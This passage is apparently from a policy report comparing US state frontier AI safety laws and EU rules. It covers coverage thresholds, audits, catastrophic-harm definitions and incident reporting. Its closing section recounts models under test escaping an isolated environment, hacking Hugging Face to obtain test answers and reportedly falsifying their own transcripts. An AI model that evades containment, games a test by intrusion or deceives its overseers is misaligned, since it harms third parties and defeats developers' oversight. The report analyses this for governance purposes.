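The business groups objected that a company could face a $1 million fine over a paperwork error, and they asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. The enacted text gives no such period. Even so, the maximum fine is small for the companies concerned, at 0.2 percent of the $500 million revenue threshold. The total penalty could depend heavily on how a court counts violations, which the act doesn't explain. A lab that ignored part of its framework for a year might have committed one violation or hundreds.

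### What a published promise is worth

Large AI companies had safety frameworks before California required them. In a letter supporting SB 53, which the legislative analysis quotes, Anthropic said that it already published one and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had taken similar approaches. Before SB 53, if a company did not follow its framework, an authority would probably have had to argue that the broken promise misled consumers. Now the failure to follow the framework is itself a violation, even if no customer read the document and nobody was harmed.

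The state can enforce the limits that a company sets for itself, but it can't set stricter ones. For example, a lab might promise in its framework not to release any model that passes a certain test of bioweapons knowledge until it has added specific safeguards. If the lab releases such a model without them, the attorney general can seek a fine. But the lab could also decide that the test is too cautious, replace it with a harder one, and publish the change with its reasons. It would then be free to release the model. On a literal reading, it could even publish the change after the release, as long as it did so within 30 days of making the change.

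The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, defends this approach. In its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because detailed rules would soon fall behind the technology. A particular biology test written into law in 2025 might have been useless a year later, whereas a company can replace an outdated test in weeks. Anthropic also warned in its letter that companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with rivals as models become more powerful. A common legal duty makes such cuts harder to hide.

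Fining companies for breaking the promises in their frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. A promise such as "We will assess biological risks and apply appropriate safeguards" is almost impossible to violate. A framework with numerical thresholds and named safeguards gives the public much more information, but it also gives the attorney general more to enforce. Publicity may encourage companies to be more specific, since journalists and researchers can compare their frameworks. Whether that is enough will depend on how much customers, investors and employees care if a framework is vague.

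### New York adds registration and a supervisor

New York's RAISE Act originally went further than SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the version that reached Governor Kathy Hochul in 2025 would have prohibited the release of a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The state, and eventually the courts, would have helped decide how much risk was unreasonable.

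Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed with the legislature on amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026. The amendments replaced the original article with one based on SB 53 and removed the prohibition. They also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

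The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its main addition to the Californian model is registration. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of running the scheme. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its contacts and its main owners. For a privately held company, the main owners are everyone who holds a stake of at least 5 percent or held one in the past five years. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially.

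The filing requirement gives the state a public list of the companies it supervises, people it can call, and money to pay its staff. It differs from a usual licence because the statement contains no safety test results, and the act gives the state no power to reject a statement because a model looks dangerous. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. California has no such list, and its emergency office must rely on the state budget. The legislative analysis put that office's costs under SB 53 at perhaps a few million dollars a year.

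The supervisor is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. Unlike its Californian counterpart, it can write rules to implement the whole act and add reporting or publication requirements. That power could matter more than the fines. RAISE requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each of the ten subjects, while SB 53 requires only a description of how the company "approaches" them. A rule defining "in detail" could make vague frameworks harder to defend.

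The office got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Governor Hochul said then that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" to shut a model down. That would probably take new legislation, because the extra requirements RAISE mentions are about reporting and publication.

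The attorney general, Letitia James, is responsible for enforcement in court and set up an AI unit in November. According to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), the unit will lead enforcement of RAISE and help enforce the state's chatbot laws. The same lawyers may therefore examine both a company's safety framework and how it treats suicidal users.

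RAISE has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York must rely on the state's general protections. James has tried to make up for this. In September she urged workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's secure portal, where they can remain anonymous, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), a local news report.

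### How audits vanished from two bills and survived in a third

Under the California and New York laws, a company writes its own framework, assesses its own models and reports on its own compliance. Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, complained that "the AI companies grade their own homework", according to the website anintent.pages.dev, which took the quote from another outlet. An attorney general can check a company's claims but first needs a reason to investigate, and might never have one if the company skipped a promised test and said nothing.

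Legislators had tried to solve this problem from the start. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required yearly audits by independent assessors. Its successor, SB 53, included a section on independent third-party audits, according to an August analysis by Stanford Law School (2025). The audit requirement would have taken effect in 2030, but amendments on September 5, about three weeks before Newsom signed the bill, removed it and cut the top fine from $10 million to $1 million.

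Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. The legislative record is consistent with that account, although it doesn't show who asked for which deletion. The three business groups thanked legislators for the changes but still opposed the bill unless it was amended further. An earlier version of New York's RAISE bill also contained an audit clause that the final law omits.

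Illinois then required a yearly audit, which California and New York had not. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the audit as the law's significant step beyond the earlier two. Pritzker said, in remarks reported by the Daily Herald, that the choice was between guardrails and allowing "a handful of actors to evade accountability". That is a reason for some kind of frontier law, but it doesn't explain why the audit requirement survived in Illinois after failing in California and New York.

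Part of the answer may be that large developers already had to prepare frameworks for California by 2026, so Illinois could take those documents for granted and concentrate on checking them. Illinois also gave the companies until 2028 to get ready. The *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a separate Illinois General Assembly bill from Representative Daniel Didech, also proposed third-party audits of large frontier developers.

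### What an Illinois auditor will check

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days to comply. The auditor must be competent, follow generally accepted auditing standards, and have experience working with technical experts in frontier model safety. The Act doesn't create a register of approved auditors. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The company pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result.

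That rules out the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the company still chooses its auditor, and an auditor who wants the same contract next year has a reason to be lenient. The act doesn't require companies to change auditors periodically.

The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the published documents. The company can require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and can forbid copying or note-taking. The auditor's report must state whether the company has "substantially complied", explain any material departures, assess the company's internal controls in detail, and describe the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it.

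Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Both can ask for access to the report, but the act lets the company keep its redactions, so the auditor may see more than the officials who enforce the law.

The audit tests compliance with the part of the act that covers frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other parts, so an auditor would examine them only indirectly, for instance through the company's commitments in its framework on handling incidents. The auditor does not have to decide whether the models are safe, so a company that follows its own limits should pass even if those limits are weak. A company that misses a few demanding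 limits may have to publish its failures.

Still, the audit closes the gap that troubles critics of SB 53. If the lab in the example promised a bioweapons test before each release, an outside auditor would ask to see the results. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a shift from transparency to verification. Illinois also lets a developer comply with a federal standard in place of SB 315, but only if that standard requires equivalent audits.

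In whistleblower protection Illinois follows California, with one useful extension. It amended its general whistleblower law so that any employee, and not only safety staff, has protection for reporting a violation of SB 315 in good faith. The main differences between the three laws are these:

| Subject | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 |
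| Registration | None | From January 1, 2027, with renewal every two years | From January 1, 2027, with yearly renewal |
| Supervising body | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
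| Who pays for supervision | The state | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |

California has since returned to independent audits, an idea it had dropped. StateScoop reports that in September 2026 Newsom ordered officials to speed up a new system for auditing the safety of AI models and to explore further requirements for the most advanced developers.

### The compliance record so far

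Only SB 53 has been in force long enough to have a record. Publishing a framework was the easy part for the leading companies, which already had one or could adapt one. Anthropic, for instance, published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect.

The first prominent accusation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and the group argued that this rating triggered extra safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, that the extra safeguards were meant for models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that it had complied with the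 law. Because SB 53 enforces commitments that companies write themselves, disputes over what those commitments mean are to be expected.

A more serious test came that summer, when California opened a formal investigation of OpenAI over a hack involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). But Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, called the omission a mistake.

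California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. The lawsuit alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Its claims include public nuisance and deceptive statements about safety (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). Public nuisance is a centuries-old doctrine that covers unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as safety. California's most important case against a frontier developer thus relies on general law, even though the state has a statute written for such companies.

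No fine under SB 53 was publicly known as of early December 2026. This is weak evidence of compliance, because incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports are all exempt from California's public records law. The state must publish anonymized summaries of the incident and whistleblower reports every year, starting on January 1, 2027, and will have to decide how much detail the first ones include. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that California's decisions in carrying out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

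New York's Department of Financial Services has opened registration, the first step in compliance, and large frontier developers must file by January 1, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois requires registration from the same day, but the first auditor's report there won't be public until at least 2028.

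## How do the laws decide which companies are covered?

Whether a company is a large frontier developer depends on its revenue and the training compute of its models. Most consumer AI laws instead apply based on what a product does, how a business uses it or, occasionally, how many people use it. Companies that train large models must work out whether they are large frontier developers by New York's registration deadline of January 1.

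### Compute and revenue

SB 53's first threshold is 10^26 computing operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The figure is a cumulative total, although CSIS describes it as operations per second. A chip that sustained 400 trillion operations a second would take nearly 8,000 years to reach the threshold, and a data centre with 30,000 such chips would take a little over three months. The threshold applies only to general-purpose models, so a weather forecasting model would fall outside the act however much computing power it used.

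The second threshold is $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A developer must add the revenue of its affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that have the same controlling owner. A conglomerate therefore can't avoid coverage by putting its AI lab in a small subsidiary. Money from investors doesn't count as revenue, so a start-up that had raised $5 billion but sold nothing would be below the threshold even if it was training the most powerful model in the world.

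SB 53's basic duties also apply to developers below its revenue threshold, as the California State Assembly confirms in its analysis of the bill. CSIS wrongly describes the act as covering only developers with at least $500 million in revenue, and it gives the start date as January 2027 instead of January 2026.

New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds. Some earlier bills also considered the cost of training. SB 1047 would have covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if that computing cost at least $100 million, and an early version of RAISE had a similar test.

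The EU sets lower compute thresholds than the American laws and has no revenue threshold. According to CSIS, basic duties on documentation and copyright start at 10^23 operations, and the heaviest duties start at 10^25, a tenth of the American figure. EU law presumes that a model above the higher threshold poses a systemic risk, but the provider can try to rebut this. The European AI Office can also apply the same duties to a model below 10^25 by designating it.

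### Later training counts too

After the first training run, developers usually go on to fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, and to reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training rewards its successes. SB 53 adds the compute for these later stages to the original run. If a lab used 7×10^25 operations in the first run and 4×10^25 in reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1×10^26 would make the result a frontier model, even though neither stage would cross the threshold alone. The act can also cover a developer well before it reaches that total, if it has begun training and intends to use that much compute.

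When a company fine-tunes somebody else's model, the original training run counts towards the model's total computing power, so the fine-tuned version may well be a frontier model. But the text that AGORA reproduces defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to exceed the threshold. The tutoring company could therefore fine-tune a model trained with 2×10^26 operations without becoming a frontier developer, because the lab did nearly all of the computing.

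The act is less clear about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The stronger model's compute contributed to the result, but the text mentions only the original training run and later changes to an existing model. The most natural reading is that a small distilled model stays below the compute threshold even if the stronger model was far above it.

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act had a separate category for distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute. CSIS links this category to concern about DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model released in January 2025. Legislators later dropped the category. CSIS points out that a rule limited to one technique would have missed small, powerful models that developers made in other ways.

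### Products, uses and users

In consumer AI law, coverage usually depends on the product, such as a companion chatbot, or the use, such as screening job applicants. California's AI Transparency Act is unusual because coverage depends on the number of users. It applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state and has more than one million monthly visitors or users. These companies must help people recognise AI-generated images, video and audio, for example by offering a free detection tool. The number of users is a reasonable test for that purpose, since a popular image generator can spread many more fakes than an obscure one. It is a poor guide to catastrophic risk, because a model with only a few hundred users, all of them inside the company that trained it, could be far more dangerous than a modest image app with a million.

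### Four invented companies

The following example applies all these triggers to four companies. Alder, Birch and Dogwood train general-purpose models and sell them in both the United States and the EU, but only to other businesses. Alder and Dogwood each have $5 billion in annual revenue. Cedar runs a companion app on a model licensed from Alder.

| Company | State frontier laws | EU rules for general-purpose models | Consumer AI law |
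|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, a rich lab with a 2×10^26 model | Full duties, as a large frontier developer | Highest tier | Mainly the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices |
| Birch, a start-up with the same model and $100 million in revenue | In California, the basic duties of a frontier developer | Highest tier | Same as Alder |
| Cedar, an app with five million monthly users | None | None, unless it substantially modifies the model | Companion chatbot laws, and probably the AI Transparency Act if the app makes images, video or audio |
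| Dogwood, a rich lab whose best model took 5×10^25 operations | None | Highest tier | Same as Alder |

Birch's model is the same as Alder's, so it is just as dangerous. Birch has fewer legal duties because it has less money. The California Legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", but Birch is small and not behind the frontier. Its lighter treatment makes sense as a way to keep compliance affordable, but not as a response to lower risk.

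Dogwood is the more awkward case because no state frontier law covers it, even though it can easily afford to comply and its model may be just as capable as Alder's if its engineers are better. The EU's rules do cover Dogwood, which is well above their threshold.

### Does more compute mean more danger?

Compute has advantages as a trigger for coverage. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, and a single number is easier to apply than a judgment about risk. Larger training runs have also tended to produce more capable models, and a model needs some capability before it can help anyone build a weapon.

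The American line of 10^26 operations also keeps the number of covered models small. CSIS cites Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much compute went into notable models. As of May 2026, Epoch listed three models above that line: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Around fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. On those figures, the EU's highest tier, which starts at 10^25, covered about six times as many models as the American line.

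The true numbers may be quite different. According to Our World in Data, a research publisher that charts the estimates, about half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch's database have no compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading models. By December the highest estimate was about 9.4×10^26 operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

A fixed compute threshold can become outdated by covering models that are no longer exceptional or by missing dangerous ones. The compute used for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, so unexceptional models may eventually cross the threshold. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned soon after SB 53 passed that the act could come to cover more developers for this reason. But better methods also allow developers to reach the same capability with less compute, a trend that Epoch AI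 tracks with its capabilities index. Suppose a lab needed 3×10^26 operations to train a dangerous model, and improved methods then made training three times as efficient. A rival could build an equally dangerous model with 10^26 operations, and it would not be a frontier model under SB 53, because the act's definition requires more than 10^26.

### Frontier models below the frontier line

Evidence that this had already happened came on December 4, 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high.

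*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, cites a clarification on Twitter that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. That brings it close to what SB 53 counts. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may well have used more.

If Nesov is right, Anthropic is still a large frontier developer, but many of the act's duties don't extend to its smaller models. The transparency reports, the safety framework and the summaries of risk from internal use have to cover only frontier models. The act encourages but doesn't require companies to report critical safety incidents involving other models. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is also limited to risk from frontier models, because that is how the act defines catastrophic risk. If a company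 lied to its customers about the dangers of a smaller model, the authorities would probably have to use general consumer protection law.

Other duties apply to the company. Once a developer has trained one model above the threshold, the act protects its safety staff from retaliation. If its revenue is high enough, it must also register in New York and hire an auditor in Illinois. The developer might still be covered after switching to more efficient models, since California's definition includes anyone who "has trained" a frontier model. A company that had never trained a model above the threshold would have none of these duties, whatever its models could do. Dogwood is in that situation, which no longer seems far-fetched after Kaplan's disclosure.

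The immediate effect may be small, because leading labs already publish safety reports that no law requires. But California can't fine a company for not publishing a report that the act doesn't require. A company could choose to extend its framework to smaller models, although it is unclear whether the attorney general could enforce the commitments covering those models.

The disclosure affects the EU's rules less, because a model trained with 5×10^25 operations is still at five times the threshold for the highest tier. But Kaplan said that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26, so some may be closer to the EU threshold. The disclosure doesn't affect chatbot laws, which apply to a companion service regardless of how many operations went into training its model.

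Coverage is also hard for outsiders to check. Outside researchers had overestimated the compute of some of the most closely watched models, and only the company could correct them. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, with the aim of making coverage simple to determine, knowable early, and "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". Using compute as the test serves the first two aims well but the third poorly.

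The California Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. The department reviews only comments it received before June 1, 2026, six months before Kaplan's disclosure, though it could still consider the disclosure as a recent development. The department can only recommend changes, so the Legislature would have to pass any new definition. Ziosi and colleagues list the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

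### Testing what a model can do

A law could instead cover any model that tests show has a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. Dogwood would be covered if tests found such a capability in its model, while a developer that had used a great deal of compute to train a mediocre model would not.

The main objection is that nobody can run the test until a model exists, and by then thieves may already have had a chance to steal it. A compute threshold lets a developer plan its security before training starts. Tests are also expensive, and every developer might have to run them to find out whether the law applied. A low compute threshold would solve the cost problem, because only developers above 10^25 operations, for example, would need to test. Dogwood would be one of them. The test results would still not be available any earlier, although a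 developer could test partly trained versions of a model during training.

Test results can also understate what a model can do. A model may fail because the testers gave it poor instructions or too few tools, then succeed with a more skilful user. Legislators could require testers to make a serious effort to draw out a model's abilities, but it would be hard to define how much effort is enough.

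Pretraining loss is available sooner. It measures how well a model can compress text before reinforcement learning begins, and researchers use it to forecast how strong the model will be. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each lab would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, but named three drawbacks of basing limits on loss.

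Both scientists were discussing voluntary limits on the pace of development. If a statute used loss, it would also fail to measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Two models with the same loss could differ greatly in the harm they could do.

### Letting officials designate models

Designation lets officials cover a dangerous model that falls below the threshold without lowering it for every other model. The EU's criteria include a model's size, its benchmark results and its number of registered users, so officials can consider both what a model can do and how widely people use it. If California had this power, it could designate Dogwood's model without also covering a hundred harmless models of the same size.

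Companies can reasonably object that they won't know in advance whether officials will designate them. Officials may also be slow, or may come under political pressure to spare a local company. Published criteria and a right to ask for reassessment, both of which the EU has, reduce the risk of arbitrary decisions. But they don't help when officials don't know a model exists, and a lab could use a powerful model internally for months before anyone outside knew enough to designate it.

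An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required the attorney general to report to the Legislature if they found that smaller developers, or developers well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk. CSIS compares this to the EU's designation power, but it was weaker because the attorney general could only have proposed a solution, and covering these developers would have required new legislation. This would have been more democratic than designation but much slower, as CSIS acknowledges, and delay matters when a model is already in use.

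### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, argues that frontier rules should instead apply to the large companies that develop the most powerful AI, with a trigger such as yearly spending on AI research and development. Much of the risk depends on how a company behaves, including how well it guards its models and how it uses them internally, and the training compute of a single model is a poor indicator of that behavior.

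Kaplan's disclosure strengthens their case. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a leading lab may spend heavily on experiments even if the final training run is fairly cheap. DeepSeek-R1, for example, reportedly cost only $6 million, but CSIS notes that hundreds of experiments came before the final run. A pending Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would cover a developer only if it had spent more than $5 million on compute for the model and more than $100 million on developing models over the previous 12 months. The second condition covers spending across the company's whole programme.

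*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, was sceptical of general thresholds based on the developer. A rich company may train only modest models, and a small one may build something dangerous, which becomes more likely as efficient methods spread. Supporters of entity-based rules can reply that the most dangerous capabilities will usually appear first at the companies that spend the most, so a government with few inspectors should start there. That is a good argument, but it is a weak reason to ignore a small company once its models have caught up.

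Some proposals test both the company and the model. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists several measures of a company's scale. They include more than $1 billion raised for AI development and more than 500 employees working on AI, so a well-funded start-up with no sales could meet the scale test. The company's AI systems would also have to exceed a capability threshold set by a new state commission (California Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). The initiative would therefore avoid covering rich companies with harmless models, but the commission would face the same difficulties as anyone else in testing what models can do.

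The Newsom administration has since suggested much broader coverage, recommending in November 2026 that the state set baseline standards for "all AI companies" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Taken literally, that would include both Dogwood and the tutoring company. Unless legislators varied the standards by risk, small firms would face burdens that SB 53's thresholds were meant to spare them.

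A narrower amendment could fix part of the problem by extending a large frontier developer's duties to its most capable models, regardless of their compute. SB 53 would then cover the Claude models that advance the frontier, provided that Anthropic qualifies as a large frontier developer because of a larger model. Dogwood would still not be covered, because it has never trained a model above the compute threshold.

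## Which harms count, and why does one body of law act earlier?

A company covered by one of these laws owes duties only for the harms that the law counts. Consumer AI law can act on one person's loss, while the American frontier laws cover catastrophes. This difference in scale explains much of why the frontier laws act earlier. A company can usually pay for a small harm afterwards, but no company could pay for the worst disasters.

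### The size of a catastrophe

Consumer AI law generally sets no minimum number of victims. The FTC has accepted since 1980 that a small harm to many people can amount to substantial injury.

SB 53's minimum is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The text that AGORA reproduces also limits the causes. The model must contribute to the harm by doing at least one of these things:

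- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The figures describe the disaster that a developer must plan for, so the duties apply before anyone has died. A large developer that has never hurt anyone must still assess whether its next model could help somebody release a pathogen. The figures are hard to use in planning, because a developer can hardly tell a risk of 40 deaths from a risk of 60 before an attack happens.

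Several kinds of harm fall outside the definition. Lost share value doesn't count as property damage, so a cyberattack that wiped $20 billion off a bank's market value and did $300 million of other damage would not meet the threshold. Harm that builds up slowly across many users is also hard to fit under the definition, because the threshold applies to each incident separately. The act also excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer can't excuse dangerous instructions by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same ones.

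New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk in nearly the same way as California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists fraud among the causes in Illinois's definition. That probably adds little, because California already counts theft by false pretense, or getting someone's property by lying. Morrison Foerster reports that New York and California share one definition. But *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, quotes an extra condition in New York's clause on models that evade control. The evasion must happen "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". If the alert quotes the clause correctly, New York's definition of catastrophic risk is partly circular.

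The EU's nearest equivalent is "systemic risk", which the AI Act defines without a threshold for deaths or financial damage. It covers risks from the most capable general-purpose models that could significantly affect the EU market through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Like the American laws, the Code of Practice lists weapons, cyber offences and loss of control, but it also lists harmful manipulation, which brings the EU's frontier rules closer to the concerns behind chatbot laws.

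### One death, and 10,000 small losses

Suppose a man tells a companion chatbot that he is thinking about suicide, the chatbot encourages him, and he dies. His family could bring a product liability claim, and the state could ask whether the operator had the self-harm protocol that SB 243 requires. The death would not count as a catastrophe under SB 53, because only one person died and the chatbot's conduct doesn't clearly match any listed cause. The developer probably wouldn't have to report it. A loss of control that causes even one death is reportable, but the act doesn't define "loss of control", and a chatbot that gives a terrible answer in ordinary use has not escaped anyone's control in the usual sense.

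The answer could be different in the EU, where a "serious incident" includes an event that directly or indirectly leads to one person's death. If the chatbot ran on a model in the EU's highest tier, the model's provider might have to report the death to the European AI Office, which supervises these models.

Suppose another app advertises a free trial, then charges 10,000 subscribers $100 each and refuses refunds. A consumer authority could bring this as an ordinary deception case without asking how the AI works. The total loss of $1 million is a thousandth of SB 53's property threshold. Even if 20 million subscribers lost $2 billion, SB 53 would not apply, because the losses would result from the company's deception rather than any model behavior on the law's list.

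The case would come closer to qualifying if an AI agent had devised the scheme and taken the money with no meaningful human oversight. That would look like theft by false pretense, which is a qualifying cause, but a $1 million loss would still be far too small.

### What developers must report, and how fast

Incident reports are supposed to tell the government what went wrong. SB 53 requires frontier developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident:

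- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury (the weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has them can run the model);
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

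In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) note that New York and Illinois define these incidents identically and that three of the four kinds require actual harm. The purpose of this body of law is to prevent disasters, yet if a foreign spy agency stole the weights of a dangerous model, the developer would have no duty to report the theft until someone was hurt.

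SB 53's whistleblower chapter uses a slightly wider definition, which also covers a theft of weights that leads only to property damage. That definition helps determine which employees are protected, but it doesn't extend the company's duty to report.

The deadlines differ more than the definitions. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* points out that New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days. Illinois also has a 72-hour deadline, according to Illinois Senate Democrats. All three states have a 24-hour deadline for emergencies. The AI Act requires reports "without undue delay" and leaves the number of days to the Code of Practice.

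| Rules | Usual deadline | Shorter deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| New York's RAISE, from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | 24 hours, on the same condition |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | 24 hours, on the same condition |
| EU Code of Practice | 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment, and 10 days for a death | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |

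The code allows longer for a death than for a computer break-in, probably because a break-in may still be spreading to other victims, while it can take time to work out whether a model contributed to a death.

In California and New York, the 24-hour report goes to a body that can respond to the danger, such as the police. The ordinary report goes to the state's supervising office and can be very short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the company was using the model internally. Developers can choose to add information later. Members of the public can also file reports, though California's emergency office has no duty to review them.

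### Did the Hugging Face hack have to be reported?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, could carry out cyberattacks. It had put them in an isolated environment with no internet access and turned off some of the safeguards that its public products use. The models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test, apparently without any human telling them to.

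Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test, according to KQED. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI explained its role on July 21. In the blog post that KQED quotes, OpenAI said it needed to improve its models' alignment (how reliably they act as intended), its protections during tests, and its monitoring of internal testing.

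The incident didn't fit the loss-of-control category because nobody suffered bodily injury, though most people would call it a loss of control. The financial damage was also far below the $1 billion threshold. That left only the deception category, which has several conditions. Arnold and Llerena examined those conditions in July, when little about the incident was public.

They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, or might simply have used every available means to solve the task. At the time, nobody outside the company knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* later described agents that had falsified their own transcripts, the records of their actions. That makes deception much easier to argue. The exception for tests probably didn't apply either, because OpenAI designed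 the test to bring out hacking skills, not an attack on a real company.

The remaining condition, that the incident demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena considered a break-in with limited losses and no injuries too remote from mass casualties to meet it easily. One could reasonably argue that the break-in does qualify, since the models carried out an autonomous cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, two of the causes on SB 53's list. But the list is only part of the definition. A developer would still have to conclude that the break-in had made catastrophic harm materially more likely, and a company that would rather not report can easily conclude that it had not.

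SB 53 also limits its reporting requirement to frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Institute for Law & AI could not determine from public data whether the unreleased model, which did most of the damage, had passed that threshold.

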